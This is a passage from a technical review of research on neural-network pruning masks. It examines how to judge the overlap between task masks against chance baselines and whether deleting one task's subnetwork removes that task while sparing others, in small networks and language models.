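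### Better baselines than chance

An overlap higher than the formula predicts doesn't show that two tasks are related, because masks for unrelated tasks can overlap that much too. One reason is that pruning rarely removes the same share of every layer. Suppose a network has two layers of 50 weights, and every task's mask keeps 45 weights in layer 1 and five in layer 2. The overall density is 50%, so the formula predicts an IoU of 0.33. But even if the weights in each mask are chosen at random within each layer, two masks will share on average 40.5 weights in layer 1 and 0.5 in layer 2. That is 41 shared weights out of the 59 in either mask, an IoU of 0.69. Calculating the chance overlap separately for each layer corrects for this, as does shuffling each mask within its layers and measuring the overlap again.

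Masks from networks with the same starting weights can also resemble each other because magnitude pruning tends to keep weights that were already large. This is probably why BERT's masks were so alike, and shuffling doesn't correct for it.

A comparison therefore also needs an upper baseline, the overlap between repeated runs on the *same* task. Csordás and colleagues measured this on ten networks, with ten random pairs of classes each, and found an IoU of 93%, with a standard deviation of only about one percentage point across the 100 comparisons. They chose pairs of classes because such narrow tasks give sparse masks, which they expected to be less stable.

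If a network can do a task in several ways, repeated masks for that task will overlap less. Csordás and colleagues expect this to be more common with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. If repeated masks for one task have an IoU of 0.40, a different task whose mask has an IoU of 0.38 with them is about as close as a task can get, although 0.38 looks low. Sun and colleagues found that their masks for a single task varied until they added a warm-up, which is a good reason to compare repeated masks for the same task before interpreting anything else.

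Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used a design in *Break It Down* that suits this question well. They trained networks to find the odd one out of four images. In one version, three of the images show two shapes that touch, with one inside the other, and the fourth breaks this rule. The network has to detect both "inside" and "touching". They trained three networks for each rule and architecture, then ran the mask search three times for each detector in each network.

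Three runs for each detector give six pairs of masks for the same detector and nine pairs for different detectors, all from the same network and search method. Chance, layer densities and starting weights affect both sets of pairs in much the same way. If the average IoU were 0.60 within a detector and 0.58 between detectors, the masks would barely distinguish the detectors. If it were 0.60 and 0.25, with chance at 0.20, the detectors would share very little beyond what mask size explains. A difference between the two averages would show that the masks contain information about the task, but measuring how related "inside" and "touching" are would require other pairs of tasks for comparison.

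### Evidence from language tasks

Sun and colleagues measured IoU between the masks for their three language tasks. They also trained each pair of tasks both with separate, partly overlapping masks and with all weights shared. The right-hand column shows how many points better the pair did, on average, with separate masks.

| Pair of tasks | IoU | Advantage of separate masks |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech and phrases | 0.50 | 0.05 |
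| Names and phrases | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Parts of speech and names | 0.18 | 0.40 |

The pattern is plausible. Parts of speech are a good guide to where a phrase starts and ends, and the two tasks whose masks overlap most also lose the least performance when they have to share the whole network. All three tasks label the same sentences, so common inputs can't explain why one pair overlaps more than the others. However, three pairs would fall in the expected order by chance one time in six.

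The overlap expected by chance is a bigger problem. In the network that Sun and colleagues trained on all three tasks, the masks kept 50% of the weights for parts of speech, 56% for names and 45% for phrases. Random masks of those sizes would have IoUs of 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36, in the order of the table. This would put two of the three pairs well below chance, which would be very strange, since nothing in magnitude pruning makes the masks for different tasks overlap less than random ones.

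The IoUs in the table can't have been computed from those masks. The three masks' sizes add up to 151% of the network, but together they cover only 74% of it, so the overlaps between pairs must add up to at least 77%. IoUs of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.18 would give only about 65%. The IoUs presumably come from other masks, perhaps sparser ones, so their chance levels are unknown. If both masks in a pair kept 30% of the weights, for example, an IoU of 0.18 would be the level expected by chance.

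The coverage figure is more reliable. Three random masks of the same sizes would together cover 88% of the three-task network, but the real masks cover only 74%, so they overlap more than chance would predict. However, all three started from the same warmed-up weights, which could produce the extra overlap even if the tasks were unrelated.

### Evidence from image tasks

*Voting from Nearest Tasks* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) made a much larger comparison. It drew 1,000 tasks from each of two image datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Each task was to tell five randomly chosen classes apart. For every task, the researchers pruned a pretrained network by 90%, removing whole filters from convolutional networks and whole neurons and attention heads from a vision transformer. They then sorted pairs of tasks into five groups by similarity and calculated the IoU of their masks in each layer.

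More similar tasks shared more filters, neurons and heads in every network tested. Overlap fell with depth, but the gap between similar and dissimilar tasks widened. This fits the common view that early layers detect edges and textures, which any image task can use, while later layers detect features useful only for some tasks. Chance overlap is about 0.05 for masks that keep 10%, and it is the same for similar and dissimilar tasks if pruning is equally heavy in each layer, so mask size probably doesn't explain the gap.

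Zhao and colleagues measured task similarity in two ways. One uses WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree, so that "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "truck". The other, LEEP, runs a network pruned for one task on the images of another and estimates how well its predictions would transfer. In the vision transformer, LEEP separated the groups more clearly, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that it is the more accurate measure. The clearer separation could also arise because LEEP's score is computed from the pruned network, so the mask affects both the similarity and the overlap, and the two are bound to be correlated to some extent. WordNet similarity doesn't depend on the mask, and the pattern still appears with it, so WordNet's gap is more convincing evidence even though it is smaller.

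Some of the similar tasks may be partly identical. When each task has five classes drawn from 100, about 23% of task pairs share at least one class, and those pairs naturally count as similar. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the figure is only about 2.5%, but these pairs could still make up much of the most similar group. Excluding every pair that shares a class would show how much of the effect remains.

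Zhao and colleagues pruned their convolutional networks by keeping the filters with the highest average activity on the task's images. Similar images will activate the same filters whatever task the network performs on them. So the overlap may mostly reflect similarity between the images, and be much weaker evidence that the computations are similar.

In *Routing the Lottery*, Stefański, Presta and Byra (2026) gave each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, another image collection, its own mask on one shared network, using iterative magnitude pruning from common starting weights. They trained each subnetwork to tell its class from the rest, then compared the masks' IoU with the classes' WordNet similarity. In the shallow layers, all the masks were very similar, with an average IoU of 0.86. In the deep layers, the average was 0.31, and related animals (cat, dog, horse and deer) overlapped slightly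 more (0.33 to 0.36) than unrelated classes (0.27 to 0.31).

Chance alone could produce the average overlaps. Random masks would have an IoU of 0.86 if they kept 92% of the shallow weights, and 0.31 if they kept 47% of the deep ones, and magnitude pruning can easily be this uneven between layers. The small difference between related and unrelated classes is more informative because the masks are compared within the same layers. But it could also come from differences in how many weights the masks keep in each layer. Random masks would cover the whole range from 0.27 to 0.36 if they kept between about 43% and 53% of the deep weights. Stefański and colleagues removed the same total number of weights for every class, but the share removed from each layer could still vary. Repeated runs for the same class would show whether differences of a few hundredths are stable.

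The match with WordNet was also uneven. The rank correlation between mask overlap and WordNet similarity was 0.6 to 0.7 for cats and deer, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for aeroplanes and trucks. Each of the ten classes has just nine others to compare with, so even 0.7 is borderline evidence. The correlation depended on how much had been pruned. In the shallow and middle layers it peaked at 20% to 35% sparsity and then fell, whereas in the deep layers it rose until about 55%. Researchers who chose different sparsity levels could therefore get noticeably different impressions.

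At high sparsity, overlap can be a sign that pruning has damaged the network. Stefański and colleagues found that the masks in their CIFAR-10 network stayed fairly distinct until they had removed 70% to 80% of the weights. Beyond that, accuracy collapsed and IoU rose sharply, although the classes were no more related than before and random masks overlap less as they get sparser. The researchers attribute the rise to extreme pruning forcing the subnetworks onto the same few weights, which destroys their specialisation.

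The newest and weakest evidence comes from Christopherson and colleagues, who trained masks for several medical image tasks on one frozen network with random weights and present the result as preliminary. Under the slogan "similar tasks, similar masks", they report that the mask for diagnosing breast cancer from ultrasound overlaps a lot with the mask for classifying skin lesions and less with the mask for recognising retinal disease.

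The study compares the overlap with the 50% that two random masks of half density would share (an IoU of 0.33), a check most studies omit. But its method doesn't fix the density of the final mask. Real weights compete with dummy entries for places, so the number of real weights kept can vary, and the overlap expected by chance varies with it. If two masks each kept 60% of the weights, 60% of one would be in the other by chance. The judgement of which tasks are similar is also debatable. Breast ultrasound and skin lesion images both concern cancer, but ultrasound and retinal scans are both grey cross-sections of tissue, while the skin images are colour photographs of a surface. Someone guessing in advance might well have picked the retinal task as closer to ultrasound.

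### Evidence that inputs and outputs matter more

Csordás and colleagues tested relatedness more directly, using arithmetic tasks where it is clear what the network has to compute. In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers and output only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified which one to perform. In another experiment, a network received four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and had to output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. The two sums used the same operation but had separate inputs and outputs.

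Csordás and colleagues found little sharing between the two additions. The first and last layers could not share anything, because the two sums use different neurons there, but the layers in between could have used one adding mechanism for both and mostly didn't. To rule out the possibility that the network needed two mechanisms to do both sums at once, they also trained networks that received one pair of numbers at a time, and got the same result. Addition and multiplication shared a good deal in the input and output layers and less in the middle. If overlap reflected relatedness, the two additions should have shared much more than addition and multiplication did.

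The proposed explanation is that the network can reuse its weights for addition only if it brings both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format. This is hard to learn in an ordinary network, where the weights that carry information also transform it, so learning addition twice is easier.

A third experiment supports the same conclusion. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels in its own fixed way, and froze the weights that each task used. To make reuse as easy as possible, they gave each task a new first layer, which could undo the scrambling and in principle let every task reuse all the later layers. While plenty of weights were free, tasks still shared less than 20% of their weights with earlier ones. Sharing rose only as free weights ran out, starting in the small output layer. Even random selection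 would produce that rise, because the share of weights that belong to earlier tasks keeps growing. When the researchers started each new mask with a strong preference for weights already in use, the later layers did share substantially, so the network could reuse its weights, but ordinary training did little to encourage this.

These networks are small and their tasks are artificial, and a large pretrained model may reuse far more. But the findings fit most of the positive evidence well. In the image studies, similar tasks are tasks with similar-looking pictures, so shared inputs would produce the same pattern. The best counterexample is the overlap between parts of speech and phrases, where the inputs were the same for every pair, but it rests on three pairs, and how much overlap to expect by chance is unknown.

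Sun, Hassani and colleagues (2022) found in *DiSparse* that masks for different tasks were "strikingly similar" even before training. They studied networks that do several vision tasks on the same image, such as labelling objects and estimating depth. The tasks share the main body of the network, and each has its own output section. To make each task's mask, they scored the shared weights using that task's loss alone and kept the highest-scoring ones.

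The scoring formula helps explain the overlap. For an untrained network, the score is essentially the size of *w* × *g*, the weight times its gradient. The weight *w* is the same for every task. The gradient *g* combines the signal reaching the weight with an error signal from the task's output. Because the tasks use the same images, only the error signal differs between them. For pretrained networks, Sun, Hassani and colleagues multiply the size of the gradient by *w*<sup>2</sup>, which gives the shared weight even more influence. Almost identical masks therefore don't show that two tasks need the same learned features.

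They also found a "watershed" layer, after which the overlap drops sharply, and suggest that tasks gain nothing from sharing weights beyond it. This resembles the decline with depth in the image studies. We would also expect it if inputs drive much of the overlap, because early layers are close to the shared image and late layers are close to the separate outputs. Overlap before training is poor evidence that the tasks are related, though they may be, since depth and object boundaries have a lot to do with each other. A fairer test would add a task with the same images but meaningless labels and check whether its mask overlaps just as much with the others.

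### Does overlap predict the damage from deletion?

Someone who wants to delete task A and keep task B cares about relatedness only as a way to predict how much the deletion will reduce performance on B. IoU is a poor predictor of this, even when the masks are reliable.

If the owner deletes all of A's mask, B loses a fraction of its weights equal to the number of shared weights divided by the size of *B's* mask. When the masks overlap only by chance, the expected fraction equals the density of A's mask. In the 100-weight example, B loses a quarter of its weights, although the overlap is slightly below chance. Unrelated tasks will still share weights if their masks are large enough, so an overlap at chance level doesn't guarantee that deleting A's mask will leave B intact. Sparser masks reduce this risk whether or not the tasks are related.

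IoU and IoMin are also symmetric, so they can't show which task would lose more of its weights if the other's mask were deleted. Suppose A's mask keeps five weights and B's keeps 50, including all five of A's. IoU is 0.1 and IoMin is 1 whichever mask is deleted. But deleting A's mask removes 10% of B's weights, while deleting B's removes all of A's.

Even the share of B's weights that is deleted is a poor guide to how much performance B loses, because some weights matter much more than others. Chang and Bergen's bigram mask for Pythia 1B kept only 0.17% of the weights. Suppose another skill's mask keeps 30% of the same set of weights, including every weight in the bigram mask. The IoU would be less than 0.006, and deleting the bigram mask would remove well under 1% of the other skill's weights. Yet removing bigram subnetworks made the models useless. Conversely, deleting a large overlap may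 do little harm, because B may have a backup for everything it shares with A.

BERT's masks for different tasks are another reason for caution, because they were very similar but most did not transfer widely without some loss of performance. The few weights on which two masks differ can evidently matter a lot, at least when the subnetwork has to learn a new task.

The three pairs of language tasks come closest to linking overlap with harm, since sharing every weight hurt performance more in the pairs with less overlap. That harm came from interference during training, when two tasks pull the same weights in different directions. Deletion would probably reverse the pattern, because deleting one task's subnetwork removes more of the weights the other task uses when the two overlap heavily.

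A direct test would take many pairs of tasks, A and B, in one network, delete the weights in A's mask, and measure how much B's performance falls. It would then check whether overlap predicts the fall better than the size of A's mask does alone. It would also need a control that deletes the same number of weights from each layer at random, to separate the effect of losing B's particular weights from the general harm of removing so many.

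Csordás and colleagues largely avoid drawing conclusions from the amount of overlap, because nobody knows how much to expect. They prefer to remove the weights and measure what happens to each task. Where this isn't possible, they advise interpreting overlap only if it is very far from a reference value. For example, digit tasks that could have shared everything shared less than 20%.

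## In small networks, does deletion remove one task and spare the others?

Deleting a task's subnetwork from a small network sometimes removes that task and spares the others. Deletion has worked best when the tasks have separate inputs and outputs, and has often failed when they share them or combine to produce a single answer. Small networks give much clearer evidence than language models because researchers can choose tasks whose steps they understand and repeat an experiment many times.

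### Two additions in one network

Csordás and colleagues got their clearest result from networks that add two separate pairs of numbers, with separate input and output neurons for each pair. The answers are modulo 100, so only the last two digits count and a random guess is right 1% of the time. The researchers tested a feedforward network, which passes signals straight from input to output, and an LSTM, which works in several steps and carries a memory from one to the next. Both networks got every sum right before deletion. The researchers then trained a mask for each pair and set the weights in one mask to zero.

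| Network | Mask deleted | Accuracy on pair 1 | Accuracy on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Pair 1 | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Pair 2 | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Pair 1 | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Pair 2 | 99% | 2% |

Deletion worked almost perfectly in the LSTM, but the feedforward network still got 20% of pair 1's sums right after losing pair 1's mask, with a standard deviation of about 13 points between runs. When the researchers instead kept only pair 2's mask, accuracy on pair 1 was 1%, no better than chance. The remaining skill at pair 1 must therefore depend on weights in neither mask, since deleting pair 1's mask leaves them in place and keeping only pair 2's mask removes them. These are the unclaimed weights from the earlier 100-weight example, which might hold a backup copy of the target task.

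However, the 1% was almost guaranteed. Pair 2 doesn't use the weights attached to pair 1's input and output neurons, so when only pair 2's mask is applied, pair 1's numbers can't enter the network.

In the table's results, deletion may only have cut the target pair off from its inputs and outputs, leaving the weights that do the adding intact. To check, Csordás and colleagues deleted pair 1's weights only from the hidden layers, which lie between input and output. In the input and output layers, they used a mask trained on both additions, which kept the connections each pair needed. The feedforward network then scored 7% on pair 1 and 62% on pair 2, and the LSTM scored 16% and 97%. So the hidden weights matter for their own pair, although in the feedforward network, accuracy on the other pair fell much more than before.

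Csordás and colleagues then repeated the hidden-layer deletion but kept every weight in the input and output layers. Accuracy was around 90% on both pairs. The network evidently had other routes through its hidden layers for adding pair 1, which worked only when the input and output layers were complete. They suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each do the job, but say that the cause is unclear. The result is a warning for anyone planning a deletion, because deleting the same hidden weights nearly destroyed a task in one set-up and hardly affected it in another.

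### Addition and multiplication

The results were much worse for the network that adds or multiplies, where both tasks use the same input and output neurons.

| Network | Mask deleted | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 20% | 17% |
| LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 1% | 2% |

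Deleting either mask from the LSTM destroyed both operations. Yet when the researchers kept either mask and removed everything else, it scored 100% on its own operation and at most 3% on the other. The feedforward network's addition mask even kept adding when the input specified multiplication. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that the network has separate modules for adding and multiplying, and would wrongly expect that deleting one would spare the other operation.

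The damage in the feedforward network was lopsided, probably because multiplication's mask was much larger than addition's. Deleting the multiplication mask could remove all of addition's weights, while deleting the addition mask could remove at most about a quarter of multiplication's weights.

These results illustrate why inverting a mask is a fair test only when the masks are disjoint. Losing the shared weights may have caused all the damage to multiplication, and deleting only addition's exclusive weights might have been harmless. Testing this would require deleting the exclusive weights and the shared weights in separate experiments. If multiplication had survived, the result would have been easier to interpret, because it would have shown that multiplication didn't need the shared weights.

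### Removing one class of image

Csordás and colleagues avoided the problem of overlap in an experiment on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained a control mask on all ten classes, then trained ten more masks, each with the pictures of one class left out. When aeroplanes are left out, for example, a weight used only to recognise aeroplanes should drop out of the mask.

They always used the control mask in the output layer so that pruning couldn't simply disconnect the "aeroplane" output. They wanted to know about the earlier layers, which detect features.

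This method keeps only the retained tasks' mask, but the comparison is better than usual because the control mask also leaves out the weights that no class needs. Any difference between the two pruned networks should therefore be due to the missing class. The nine-class mask keeps all the weights the other classes need, including those they share with the missing class.

Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a simple network and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, a much deeper one. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly, and Csordás and colleagues think even this drop may be noise from the mask training. After the deletion, the network misclassified many aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. It had presumably kept its detectors for such backgrounds because it uses them to recognise birds and ships. It also confused cats with dogs,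 and deleting the weights exclusive to one of these classes made it better at recognising the other.

The fall in accuracy may exaggerate how much each class depends on weights of its own. During the nine-class training, "aeroplane" is always a wrong answer, so the training favours masks that remove any weight pushing the network towards that answer, provided the other nine classes don't suffer. The network may therefore have become less likely to answer "aeroplane" while keeping more of its ability to tell aeroplanes apart than the fall suggests. The improvement on dogs after the removal of cats would fit this explanation. Training a new output layer on the pruned network and measuring how well it recognises aeroplanes would test it.

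### Removing half of a rule

Lepori and colleagues set a harder test, because their networks had to combine two skills to answer each question. In the odd-one-out task described earlier, the rule combined "inside" and "touching". Other versions combined one of these with the number of shapes.

They also wrote versions for BERT-Small, a four-layer relative of BERT. In one, three sentences have a singular subject and verb, such as "the farmer near the trees is old", and the fourth has either a plural subject or a plural verb. Another uses agreement between a noun and a pronoun such as "himself" or "themselves".

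For the rule about "inside" and "touching", the experiment went like this:

1. Train a network on the full rule.
2. Freeze its weights and train a mask on puzzles in which only "inside" matters.
3. Delete the weights in that mask.
4. Test the network on puzzles where the odd image is touching but not inside, and on puzzles where it is inside but not touching.

If the network has separate detectors, it should now fail when the answer depends on "inside" and still succeed when it depends on "touching". The researchers then repeated the test with "touching" as the target. They had also planned to use vision transformers, but none learned the tasks well enough.

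The table shows where deletion hurt the target significantly more than the other half of the rule, at the 5% level. ResNet50 is an image network, and Wide ResNet50 is a version with wider layers.

| Rule | Half deleted | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside and touching | Inside | No | No |
| Inside and touching | Touching | No | Yes |
| Inside and number | Inside | Yes | No |
| Inside and number | Number | Yes | No |
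| Touching and number | Touching | Yes | Yes |
| Touching and number | Number | No | No |

In BERT-Small, deletion was selective for the subject, the noun and the pronoun, but not for the verb. Across images and language, it was selective in eight of 16 cases. When Lepori and colleagues *kept* only the subnetwork, it did significantly better on its own half of the rule in all 16. As with addition and multiplication, keeping a subnetwork gave much more favourable results than deleting it.

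Each image result comes from only three trained networks, so some entries in the table could easily change with more networks. The results are also closer to a best case than an average one. For each network and each half of a rule, the researchers tried 24 combinations of settings, including how deep in the network the mask could start, and chose the one whose deletion was most selective on a separate set of puzzles. The eight successes therefore show that a selective deletion existed, but someone who hadn't tuned the mask for this purpose might have missed it. The failures are stronger evidence, because the researchers were searching for a selective deletion and still didn't find one.

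Lepori and colleagues also trained masks on networks with random weights. They again found subnetworks that could do one half of a rule and not the other, but deleting them did not remove that half and spare the other. ResNet50 fell to chance on everything, and in BERT-Small deletion often did more damage to the half that should have survived. For seven of the ten deletions they compared, the trained networks behaved significantly differently from the random ones. This is fairly good evidence that the successes reflect how trained networks work and aren't just a product of mask training.

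In networks trained on "touching" and "number", deletion was selective for "touching" but not for "number". Lepori and colleagues infer that ResNet50 keeps "touching" in a small, separate subnetwork and spreads "number" more widely. But the sizes of the masks don't fit this very well. In two of the three ResNet50s, the masks for "touching" kept roughly 40% and 30% of the weights that could be pruned, while those for "number" kept between 1% and 2.5%.

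The position of the masks may matter more. In those two networks, the search for "touching" covered only the last stage and the output layers, whereas the search for "number" covered every stage. Both detectors probably rely on the early layers, so removing even a few weights there could harm them equally.

Deletion was more reliably selective when BERT-Small had been pretrained on ordinary text than when it was trained on the puzzles from scratch. Pretraining the image networks made no obvious difference, but their pretraining data was much narrower, consisting only of images from the same puzzles.

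### Parity puzzles

Michaud and colleagues invented a task called compositional multitask sparse parity, in which they control exactly how the skills relate. The input is a string of bits. The first few are control bits, which specify the subtask, and the rest are task bits. Each subtask has its own fixed positions among the task bits, and the answer is the parity of the bits at those positions, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. If several control bits are on, the parity is taken over the positions of all the subtasks they specify.

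Suppose there are two subtasks and four task bits. Subtask 0 uses positions 1 and 3, and subtask 1 uses positions 2 and 4. With the task bits 1011, the answers are:

| Control bits | Subtask | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | {0} | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 01 | {1} | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 11 | {0,1} | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The answer to {0,1} is also the parity of the answers to {0} and {1}, so a network that has learned the simple puzzles can combine their answers to solve the composite one.

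For the pruning experiment, Michaud and colleagues used six subtasks with three positions each. They trained networks with two hidden layers on two families of puzzles. The first consists of {0}, {1}, {2} and their composite {0,1,2}, and the second of {3}, {4}, {5} and their composite {3,4,5}. The families use different control bits and task bits and share only the output, so there is little reason for either to depend on the other.

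The researchers wanted to keep {0,1,2} and lose {3,4,5}. They gave each neuron an ablation score for {0,1,2} and pruned the lowest-scoring neurons first. Accuracy on {0,1,2} dropped quickly. They then trained the pruned network on {0,1,2} for another 1,000 steps, without restoring any neurons, and much of the accuracy came back even in quite sparse networks.

The 1,000 training steps tested whether the skill had survived. A network trained only on composite puzzles can't learn them from scratch that quickly, so any skill that returns must build on something that pruning left behind. Michaud and colleagues pruned as far as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy on {0,1,2}. Even then, a little training could often restore some ability on {3,4,5}.

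The researchers tried five random seeds at each of five network widths. Whether pruning permanently removed {3,4,5} depended heavily on the seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. A single successful deletion is therefore weak evidence that a method works, even for the same task and network design.

The pruning method, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledge is simple, may be partly responsible. It scores a neuron by the size of the change in loss, ignoring whether the loss rises or falls. A neuron that serves {3,4,5} and slightly disturbs {0,1,2} would get a high score and stay in the network, even though removing it would help with {0,1,2}. But they also found neurons with high scores for most of the subtasks in both families, and no ranking can separate two skills that need the same neuron.

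### How a group lasso penalty changed the result

Michaud and colleagues got a much better result by retraining the network before pruning it. For 10,000 steps they trained it on {0,1,2} alone, adding a group lasso penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × (sum, over all neurons, of the square root of the neuron's summed squared weights)

The constant λ was 0.001. The penalty is lower for a few strong neurons than for many weak ones. If one neuron has weights of 3 and 4, the penalty counts √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the same two weights belong to different neurons, it counts 3 + 4 = 7. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by concentrating a skill in fewer neurons, and the weights of a neuron that contributes nothing to {0,1,2} shrink towards zero.

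The researchers could then prune far more neurons without losing {0,1,2}, and they couldn't recover {3,4,5} at any sparsity. This was the most thorough removal in their parity experiments.

However, pruning probably contributed little to the loss of {3,4,5}. If the task was unrecoverable at every sparsity level, it must have been lost before much pruning had occurred. The 10,000 retraining steps included no examples of {3,4,5}, so no training signal preserved it while the penalty wore it away. Repeating the retraining without the penalty would show how much forgetting would have happened anyway.

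The method protects only the skills covered by the retraining data, so it is better suited to producing a narrow network than to removing one skill from a general one. The same is true of keeping only one task's mask.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, used a similar penalty from the start of training. Their small networks learned five calculations on the same two inputs, such as *a* + *b* and *ab*. With a stronger penalty, a much smaller share of the weights was enough for each calculation, and the weights in the later layers became more specialised. But their tests kept one task's weights and removed the rest. The LSTM that could add and multiply passed the same kind of test, then lost both skills when Csordás and colleagues deleted the weights in either task's mask, so it is not yet known whether deleting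 one task's weights from these networks would spare the other tasks.

### Why tasks share weights

The simplest reason is that tasks share inputs and outputs. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the layers that handle inputs and outputs. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the early layers, where many weights mattered for several calculations even under a strong penalty. Specialisation developed mainly near the output. Deletion that spares the early layers may therefore do less harm to other tasks, but may also leave more of the target task behind.

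Tasks also share weights when one builds on another. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on four simple parity puzzles together with the composite of all four, and 27 of them learned the composite. When they trained another 40 on the composite alone, none learned it, even after two billion examples. A network probably learns the simple parities in one layer first and then combines them in the next. If so, no mask can delete a simple parity and keep the composite, because the composite depends on the weights that compute the simple parity. The same would be true of any skill that is a step in another, as addition is in long multiplication.

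{0,1,2} and {3,4,5} share only the output, so common inputs and dependence between skills don't explain much of what happened with them. Ordinary training doesn't favour separate neurons for separate skills, so a network can just as easily use a pattern of activity across many neurons to represent a feature, meaning a property of the input that it detects.

Suppose a network has two neurons and two features. Feature A activates both neurons equally, while feature B makes the first positive and the second negative by the same amount. Deleting either neuron damages A and B equally. However, A appears only in the sum of the two neurons' activations and B only in their difference, so removing the sum would delete A and leave B untouched.

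Superposition makes this problem harder to avoid. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network often needs to represent more features than it has neurons, so the patterns for different features have to overlap. If the example had a third feature, C, its pattern would have to overlap with A's, B's or both, because two neurons have room for only two fully independent patterns. Removing A's pattern would then also remove part of any pattern that overlaps with it, no matter which combination of neurons one looks at. Michaud and colleagues raise superposition as a possible reason why neurons serve several purposes, but they don't show that it caused the entanglement in their own networks.

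Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks modelled on psychology experiments. They looked for a double dissociation between two tasks, in which removing one part of the network harms the first task and spares the second, and removing another part does the reverse. The first task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the second was to report which of two stimuli was stronger.

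The researchers scored each way of dividing up the network with an index that rises when deletion damages the intended task and falls when it damages the others. In networks whose neurons use tanh, a smooth, S-shaped function, dividing up the individual neurons scored 0.00, and searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised this only to 0.08. Removing combinations of neurons, like the sum and difference in the example, raised the index to 0.37, and a more flexible choice of combinations raised it to 0.47. In networks that use a different function, softplus, deleting individual neurons scored 0.59.

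So when deleting neurons fails, the tasks may still be separable in some other way. This limits the proposal, which can only set weights or neurons to zero. One could remove a combination by editing the network's weights, but that would mean changing many of them by different amounts. Saha and colleagues also chose two tasks with no steps in common, and even then the best score in the tanh networks was well below the 0.73 they reached with softplus. A better choice of combinations can't help when tasks truly depend on each other.

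### When a second copy keeps the target alive

Redundancy also makes deletion fail. If a network has a second set of weights that can do the target task, it can still do that task after the first set is deleted. When tasks share weights, by contrast, deletion damages a task that was meant to be kept. The arithmetic networks of Csordás and colleagues gave examples of both failures.

| Target task | Retained task | Likely explanation | Example |
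|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds | Mostly separate weights | Two additions in an LSTM: 2% and 100% |
| Falls | Falls | Shared weights | Addition deleted from the LSTM that also multiplies: 2% and 6% |
| Holds | Holds | A second copy, or the wrong weights | Two additions, with only hidden weights deleted and the other layers complete: about 90% on both |

Removing a second copy of the task requires deleting more weights, for instance by finding a new mask after each deletion and deleting again. But if the tasks share weights, each extra deletion is likely to do more harm to the retained tasks. A network can easily have both a second copy and shared weights, and then there may be no good point at which to stop deleting.

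Lepori and colleagues' main measure was the accuracy on one half of the rule minus the accuracy on the other. This measure doesn't distinguish a deletion that leaves both halves intact from one that destroys both, because the difference is zero whether both stay at 100% or both fall to the 25% that guessing would give. One needs the separate scores to know why a deletion failed.

They ran one experiment that bears on redundancy. They pruned the three ResNet50s trained on "touching" and "number" before looking for the detectors, keeping only enough weights to compute the full rule, which should remove many spare copies. The results were much the same as in the unpruned networks, which suggests that spare copies weren't the main reason "number" was hard to delete.

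Dropout shows that the effect of redundancy depends on the deletion rule. Dropout disables random neurons during training, so the network can't rely on any one of them and should develop backups. Lepori and colleagues avoided dropout because it makes networks more robust to deletion. But when Csordás and colleagues removed classes from their simple image network, dropout made the drop in performance on the removed class roughly 30% to 40% larger.

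The difference may come from the deletion rule. Lepori and colleagues deleted the weights in the target's mask, which leaves any backup outside the mask in place. Csordás and colleagues kept only the weights the other nine classes needed, which would also have removed any backup used only for aeroplanes. Keeping only the retained tasks' weights is therefore the better protection against backups.

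## Can a skill or a set of facts be cut out of a language model?

Researchers have removed both skills and facts from language models, but the deletion usually damages other abilities too. Selective pruning, a method from 2024, removed most of a model's ability to predict computer code, but also lowered its accuracy on other text by about a fifth. A method that deletes individual weights made small sets of facts much harder for GPT-2 to produce, with almost no harm to its performance on the researchers' other tests. Researchers working on newer models delete far less, but they still damage useful behaviour that resembles the target.

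### How selective pruning chooses neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots start with two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of the target, such as computer code, and the retain set contains the kinds of text the model should still handle. They run both through the model, record every neuron's output *z*, and compute

importance on a dataset = average of |*z*| over that dataset

score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

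where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores about 3. A neuron that averages 3 on code and 2 on other text scores only 1.5, so it survives longer even though it is five times as active on code.

The reasoning is that most neurons output values close to zero most of the time, so a departure from zero probably carries information. Pochinkov and Schoots also tried three other measures of importance: how often the output is positive, its root mean square and its standard deviation. The effect of this choice ranged from slight to large, depending on the model. All four measures consider only how active a neuron is, not how its activity affects the answer, so they take less compute than ablation scores but are less direct. A neuron that responds weakly to code and never to anything else gets a very high score, even if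 removing it changes nothing.

The pruning then goes in rounds:

1. Score the neurons on a sample of about 100,000 next-word predictions.
2. Delete the highest-scoring 2% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers (the MLP layers).
3. Score the remaining neurons again in the pruned model, and repeat.

No feed-forward neurons are left after 50 rounds, so the user has to decide when to stop. Recalculating the scores to catch backups worked only slightly better than pruning everything in one step. The experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card.

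### How much coding ability came out, and at what cost

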